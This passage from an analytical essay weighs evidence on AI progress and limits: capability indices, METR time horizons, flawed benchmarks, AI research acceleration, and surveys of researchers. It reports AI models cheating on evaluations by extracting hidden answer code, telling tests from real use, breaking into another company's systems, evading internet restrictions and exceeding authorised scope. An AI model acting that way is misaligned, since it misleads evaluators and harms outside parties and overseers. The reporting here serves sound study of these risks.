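where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

With a = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, an easy test and a hard one would give these scores:

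| Capability (C) | Test of difficulty 120 | Test of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 2% |
| 140 | 98% | 12% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.97% | 88% |

The hard test clearly separates the last three models, but the easy one is almost useless for comparing them. Unless someone writes harder tests, even rapid improvement will eventually stop showing up in test scores.

The index's units are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. It later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. So progress on the index sped up once, around the time that reasoning models appeared, and has been steady since.

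Over the same period, effective compute grew by a factor of perhaps 10 a year, so each tenfold increase went with a gain of about 14 points. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives the rule of thumb that about five points went with a doubling in the length of task a model could usually complete. At 14 points a year, that length would double every 4.3 months.

### How METR measures task length

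METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures task length directly. Its method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them, or estimate the time.
2. Have an AI model attempt the same tasks.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long each task takes people.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

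One of the longer tasks, quoted by Understanding AI, is to speed up a trading system by writing custom code for graphics chips without breaking anything. It takes human programmers about eight hours.

METR's curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is a half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. This implies that b is about 0.86. For a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, the horizon at other success rates would then be:

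| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 320 minutes |
| 80% | 64 minutes |
| 90% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 1.5 minutes |

The last row extends the curve much further than the data can support. But it shows why a model with a horizon of several hours may still be a poor choice for a ten-minute job that has to be right.

According to a note from METR (2026), the horizon refers to the amount of human labour replaced, not how long a model can work unsupervised, and models usually finish much faster than people.

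In January 2026 METR (2026) published *Time Horizon 1.1*, based on a larger set of 228 tasks. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes (170–729) |

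METR corrected its statistical model in March, which lowered the recent horizons by up to 20%. The speed of the trend depends heavily on the starting date:

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later estimates of the doubling time mostly settled at around four months, or eightfold growth a year. That agrees with the figure from the capabilities index, but this is only weak confirmation because Naam's rule is based on the same models.

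### How far to trust the time horizons

METR has little data on long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Mythos may therefore have been capable of much more.

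The time people take to complete the same task varies a great deal. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much this affects the horizons. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the time between doublings unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR used better programmers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

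A statistical problem affects the trend more directly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in 2025, so some of the very fast growth since 2024 may have come from moving through this easier range.

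Models also cheat on evaluations. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so a single number would have meant little.

### A ceiling made by a faulty test

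SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was the standard test of coding ability for a while. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that could reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. A model that solved all 500 correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%.

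If models had levelled off at such a score, people might easily have taken it for a limit of the models, when the cause could have been a bad answer key. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could reflect memory. OpenAI concluded that the test no longer measured coding ability well.

### Results on real work

Tests tend to use tasks that a computer can mark, and companies can train models on such tasks, but much real work cannot be marked this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that models did much worse on less structured tasks.

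*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's update of 20 November 2026, which included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

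Two other tests from November had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested agents on long jobs in 11 fields, with an eight-hour limit for each. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), the best agent completed 12% of the jobs, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores by making models refuse.

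Naam makes the strongest case against the charts. Using the companies' own records of agents at work, he finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. The untidiness of real work could explain the remaining factor of three or four. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if agents improved as fast at real work as they do on tests, their real-work results would stay about 20 months behind their test results. Naam replies that they are improving much more slowly at real work and that the gap is widening. He has only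 a few months of data for this, and researchers may have been giving agents harder jobs as the agents improved. Still, the shorter time horizons are the better starting point for predicting when machines will replace researchers.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that help to design better machines. AI companies now publish some figures on this, mostly about themselves.

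OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at list prices.

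OpenAI researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, according to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch's 14.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).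 They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

On one simple reading, that means progress would have been about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raised it to 1.9 times. Employees' estimates were as high as 12 times, but METR considered these very weak evidence because one person typing faster does not speed up a whole company.

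There are good reasons for caution about the 1.9:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.
- Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.
- Naam notes that Anthropic had been behind its competitors, and much of its public acceleration came from catching up.
- The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

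Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article by thezvi, treats the result as a sign that machines may fully control their own improvement within about a year, but the public evidence is too thin to support that conclusion.

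Even a reliable figure of 1.9 would not show that the process can sustain itself. Suppose that an improvement worth one unit makes AI a better researcher, which leads to r further units of improvement, then r², and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The original improvement eventually doubles in value if r is 0.5 and grows tenfold if r is 0.9, but in both cases the process dies out. It continues without outside help only if r is 1 or more. r can't be calculated from METR's figure, because Anthropic's computers and staff were increasing at the same time. A better test would be whether progress kept accelerating at a company whose hardware and staff had stopped growing.

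### Data, power and chips

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Meta had just trained a model on 15 trillion. If training compute grows fourfold a year, and developers follow the Chinchilla rule of increasing text and parameters in equal proportion, the text they need doubles every year. They would need all 300 trillion tokens in a little over four years, around 2028.

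This limit is less serious than it once seemed, because models can now also learn by attempting problems and finding out whether they succeeded. Genewein and colleagues think such self-generated data may replace human text fairly smoothly. This kind of learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the fields where models have been improving fastest.

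Electricity may be harder to replace. Epoch AI listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If the compute for one training run grows fourfold a year, its length stays the same, and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, the power needed grows almost threefold a year. Three years after a run that used all of Colossus 2, a run would need some 22,000 megawatts, about twice New York City's peak demand. Developers can spread a run over several sites or make it longer, but not indefinitely.

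Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. METR nevertheless saw no evidence at Anthropic of a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

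### Ideas that are harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues showed in 2020 that research in many fields needs ever more people to keep up the same rate of progress. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

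AI seems to follow the same pattern, with steady gains on the capabilities index while spending and compute grow exponentially. If spending and compute grew more slowly, the gains would probably slow too. Machines that do research could make up for the shortage of human researchers, because they can be copied. But their research would also use up the easier ideas sooner, which would lower r. Nobody has measured either effect in AI well enough to know which is larger.

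### Work that people cannot judge

Developers train a model by rewarding good results, so a person or a program has to recognise them. In mathematics, software can do this even when people can't follow the argument. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If that is right, a computer could confirm a proof that no person could read in full.

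No such software exists for a legal strategy or a plan for a research programme. As long as models are worse than experts at these tasks, experts can mark their work. Once models are about as good, experts may reject a better plan or reward one that only sounds better. Training could then level off near human ability in fields where people are the only judges. This is one of the few proposed obstacles that would act close to the human level, but it is a limit of the training method. Real-world results, such as whether the client won the case, can also provide a reward, though they come slowly and depend partly on luck.

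The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Measured progress could therefore overstate or understate real progress.

### Deliberate pauses

People can also stop the trend on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised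 scope in tests.

These pauses were short. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI was testing it. In a longer pause, the companies that stopped would fall behind unless their competitors had to stop too. The companies paused because their models were taking unauthorised actions, not because the models had stopped improving.

### What a trend cannot show

Growth that will eventually level off can look exactly like growth that won't. Suppose that an ability now stands at 1 and has been doubling every four months. The table compares growth without a ceiling to an S-shaped curve with a ceiling 100 times above the present level:

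| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 39 |
| 3 | 512 | 84 |

The second column is 8ᵗ and the third is 100 / (1 + 99/8ᵗ), where t is the number of years. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to more than double it. With errors that large, nobody could use past data to tell the two curves apart, and new data would not make that possible for at least another year.

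The record to 2026 is therefore good evidence that machines are not yet at or near a ceiling on tasks that are easy to check. It is weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling far above their current level, and about work that nobody has learned to measure. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve eventually, because growth in any finite system meets obstacles, but they do not know where it will start to flatten.

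A slowdown would also be ambiguous, because the capabilities index might flatten if developers ran out of training text, money or good tests, or if their methods stopped working. Anyone who blamed an intrinsic limit would have to rule out these explanations and show that very different designs, with plenty of resources, all stopped at the same level.

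## What AI researchers have said when asked, 2006–2026

People who argue that machines will surpass human intelligence often add that few AI researchers believe in an intrinsic limit. Russell based a similar claim in 2019 only on an impression, but several groups have polled researchers about human-level AI since 2006, and a few of those polls let respondents answer "never".

Hardly any of the polls ask whether an intrinsic limit exists. Most ask for dates, or about present methods, and it is easy to confuse four different answers:

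- "Not by scaling up present methods" is a judgement about a method, and another design might succeed.
- "Not this century" is a forecast of speed.
- "It will never happen" may express belief in an intrinsic limit, but it could also be a prediction of nuclear war, a worldwide ban or a permanent shortage of money.
- "Nobody could ever build it" is belief in an intrinsic limit.

LeCun and Marcus give the first answer. Landgrebe and Smith give the last, at least for anything that runs on a computer.

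### Polls with a "never" option

The poll with the highest share of "never" answers is also the least reliable. It was taken at AI@50, a conference Dartmouth College held in 2006, fifty years after the summer workshop there that launched the field. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, participants were asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", and 41% answered "never" and another 41% "more than 50 years".

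Nobody knows how many people replied. Muehlhauser thinks many of them were probably college students, although the conference also attracted professionals. The Dartmouth (2006), the student newspaper, reported that younger scientists and postdocs gave most of the talks. The question's wording also makes "never" hard to interpret. It echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Some people may count consciousness or grief as aspects of human intelligence, so they could answer "never" and still expect machines to do every job better than people.

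In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a more careful poll. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report replies from 170 of the 549 people they invited, or 31%:

| Group | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% |
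| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% |

They asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could also tick "never" for each of the three:

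| Chance that the machine exists | Median year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 people (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 people (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 people (16.5%) |

So the share of people who answer "never" depends on how confident the question requires them to be. Someone who ticks "never" only in the last row thinks the chance will never reach 90%, which is ordinary doubt. Someone convinced that machines have an intrinsic limit below the level of a typical professional would tick it in all three rows, and at most two people did.

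This is some of the best survey evidence that few researchers believe in a limit, but over 40% of the replies came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on building AGI, which weakens it. Müller and Bostrom recognized the risk of a skewed sample, and their invitation urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. Hubert Dreyfus refused anyway, telling them the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

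Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled a more senior group in March 2016. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives the title of fellow to people who have contributed significantly to the field, usually for at least ten years. It sent 193 of them a single question for Etzioni, and 80 replied, or 41%. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a machine to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

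| Expected arrival | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

A quarter is a substantial minority of people who knew the field well. But superintelligence is a much higher standard than human-level AI, so a fellow could answer "never" and still expect machines to match people. The question was also about what "we will achieve", so a fellow could answer "never" because they expected a catastrophe or a decision to stop.

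Etzioni combined the last two rows and reported that 92.5% of the respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. One could equally combine the first three rows and report that 75% expected it to happen. Russell was among the 67.5% in the third row, as he disclosed in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), a reply to Etzioni.

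The most recent poll that let respondents say nobody could achieve AGI is small. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already existed and 3.9%, or four people, that nobody could achieve it. Even in a random sample, that second result would be compatible with a true share from about 1.5% to 10%, and Playtech does not report how Cybernews chose its respondents.

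### Dates from the AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of polls, with four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. It invited researchers from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has invited them from five conferences and a journal since 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round in detail.

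AI Impacts puts its main question in two ways. Some respondents say when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others say when they expect "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions tell people to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what society will adopt. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance:

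| Survey | Responses analysed | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts ran the last round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake.

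These surveys cannot show how many researchers would answer "never", because of how AI Impacts combines the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each researcher's pairs, then average the resulting curves. Every such curve approaches 100% over time, so none can represent an answer of "never".

For example, suppose that a researcher gives machines a 7% chance of doing every task within 10 years, 13% within 20 years and 30% within 50. The curve

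P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/140)

matches these answers almost exactly. It reaches 50% after about 97 years and 90% after about 322. But the researcher may believe that the chance will never rise above 40%, because machines probably cannot do some of the tasks at all. Her three answers would be the same, and the average would treat her as certain that machines will get there in the end.

The later forecast dates depend most heavily on the assumed shape of the curve fitted to respondents' answers. Half of the respondents estimate the chance of an event by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the combined forecast gave even odds of automating every occupation within 93 years, well beyond the 50-year mark.

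The surveys do set a loose upper bound on disbelief. If the average chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042 is 50%, the average chance that they never will cannot exceed 50%. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 671 people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, and only 10% answered "a lot". Most people who thought it impossible would presumably have given that answer, as would people who expected it next year.

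### The same question in different words

Researchers have been asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every occupation. In every survey round, the two forecast dates have been more than fifty years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so it seems the dates should be close together.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons:

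- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The question about occupations comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that will be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may make people more cautious.
- "Occupation" may suggest physical work more strongly than "task" does.
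- People may have given the date when employers will replace workers, although the question asks only what is feasible.

Answers to the question about tasks also depended on how it was asked. In 2023, people asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years ahead on average, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues weight the two versions equally because they do not know which is more accurate.

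If a change of wording can double the wait or add half a century to it, many respondents probably have no settled forecast and work one out when they see the question. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts led with the date for tasks and admitted that leaving out the answers about occupations biased this headline. Quoting 2042 without 2098 introduces the same bias.

The shift towards earlier dates is more informative than the dates themselves, since the wording of the survey questions has stayed nearly the same. The even-odds date for tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the twelve months around the release of ChatGPT. Researchers evidently changed their minds when they saw what the new systems could do, which is some reason to take their answers seriously. It also makes those answers less useful as separate evidence, because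 the forecasting argument is already based on that same progress.

### Doubts about scaling

The survey that sceptics cite most often is about current AI methods. The AAAI published it in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of the 475 people surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that the panel saw fundamental shortcomings in the systems of the time, which planned poorly over long periods, could not keep learning after training, and lacked anything like a person's memory of particular events.

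The Live Science headline *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* is fair if readers notice the word "current", because a dead end for one type of model is a limit of that method, not necessarily of machine intelligence.

In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 3.9% thought it unachievable. Another 19.4% considered present methods sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The poll is too small to measure these shares precisely, but the gap between 52.4% and 3.9% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

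It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included the reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools that developers have relied on since. A respondent could therefore see the progress of 2026 as proof that the 76% were wrong, or that they were right and these additions were necessary.

### Russell's combination of views

People on every side of the question can quote Russell. He co-wrote the 2014 article stating that there are no fundamental limits to what AI can achieve. In 2016 he told Etzioni's pollsters that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and in 2018 he told Ford that AGI still needed conceptual breakthroughs.

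He also worked on the AAAI report. When it came out, according to Live Science, he called the vast investments in scaling misplaced, because no comparable effort had gone into understanding how the models worked. He thought the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off about a year earlier, and said many experts believed AI was a financial bubble.

He thinks that machines can exceed people, that somebody will probably find out how, and that buying more chips will not be enough. These opinions are consistent, but a journalist could count him among the 92.5% who thought superintelligence was beyond the horizon, or among the 76% who doubted scaling, and a reader might wrongly conclude that he believes in an intrinsic limit.

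The evidence for his judgement that scaling had levelled off is mixed. GPT-4.5 disappointed for its size, as he would have expected. But Epoch AI's capabilities index rose faster after April 2024, about when he thought the benefits had stopped growing. Reasoning models account for part of that acceleration, and they needed a new training method as well as more compute.

### A fifth of the probability

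In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It defined AGI as a system better than 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance at 80%, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming the panel does agree by 2100, the median expert expected this to happen by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

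People often quote 2050 as the panel's even-odds date, but this leaves out the 80%. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough figure for the chance of AGI by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the expert panel considers AGI by 2050 somewhat less likely than not.

The remaining 20% has to cover AGI arriving after 2100, a war or ban stopping research, a panel failing to agree on whether a system is AGI, and an intrinsic limit that prevents AGI. The median expert therefore gives such a limit a chance of at most about 20%, and probably much less.

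The same experts expect rapid progress on narrower tasks. They gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public 2037.

### Who answers, and who does not

Etzioni's 25% is the share among those who replied. If a fraction q of the 113 silent fellows would have answered "never", the share among all 193 is

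(20 + 113q) / 193

The share is 10% if none of them would have, and 40% if half would have. His poll also had the highest response rate of those that reported a single overall figure. With a response rate of 10%, as in the latest AI Impacts survey, the replies alone are almost no guide to what the other 90% think.

A low response rate does little harm if people fail to reply for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as being busy. In *FAQ*, a defence of the AI Impacts surveys, Grace points out that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. That is a reason to prefer her surveys, but it does not show that her respondents are typical.

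People who think a poll about superhuman machines is silly may refuse to take part, as Dreyfus did, which would make belief in a limit look rarer than it is. In the other direction, Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the surveys find respondents. Those staff would probably have given earlier dates.

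The choice of profession matters more, because someone who concludes at twenty that machine intelligence is impossible is unlikely to spend a career trying to build it. The best-known arguments for an intrinsic limit have come from philosophers such as Lucas, Searle and Smith, and from the mathematical physicist Penrose, none of whom would appear on a list of authors from machine-learning conferences. AI researchers may know these arguments well, but their answers to a poll about whether AI has limits depend a lot on who chooses to enter the field.

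Respondents also have a stake in the answer. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off", and suggested that their warnings about dangerous AI help to sell it. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI, predicted that it would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Academics, who made up 67% of the AAAI's respondents, have a stake too. Few of them can afford to train a very large model, but universities can supply the new ideas the field would need if scaling were not enough.

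Companies and universities disagree about scaling, and their views match their interests closely enough that neither group's confidence should count for much by itself. This doesn't show that anybody answered dishonestly, and companies' staff do know things that outsiders don't, including how their unreleased models perform.

### What expert agreement is worth

AI researchers are well placed to know whether anyone has found an intrinsic limit. If someone had proved that no machine could match a person at physics, the proof would be famous, and thousands of researchers would have looked for a flaw in it. The rarity of "never" as an answer in most of the polls is therefore reasonable evidence for the third premise, which is only that nobody knows of such a limit.

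It is much weaker evidence that no limit exists. Suppose that there were one which nobody had discovered. Researchers would have no reason to believe in it, so they would answer the polls much as they do now. To put invented numbers on this, say that someone starts with a 10% suspicion that a hidden limit exists. She thinks the present level of agreement would be 99% likely without a limit and 90% likely with one. After reading the polls, her suspicion should be

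(0.1 × 0.90) / (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%

A bigger survey would hardly change this, because the answers of researchers who have read the same papers and watched the same products improve are not independent evidence.

AI researchers' forecast dates are less trustworthy than their knowledge of the literature. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were decades too early, and more recent forecasts have also been too late. In the 2023 survey, the average researcher expected machines to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those on the Millennium Prize list. If the machine proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture hold up, machines needed only three years. In the same survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do the electrical wiring of a new house in 17 years, about a decade before they could solve the mathematical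 problems.
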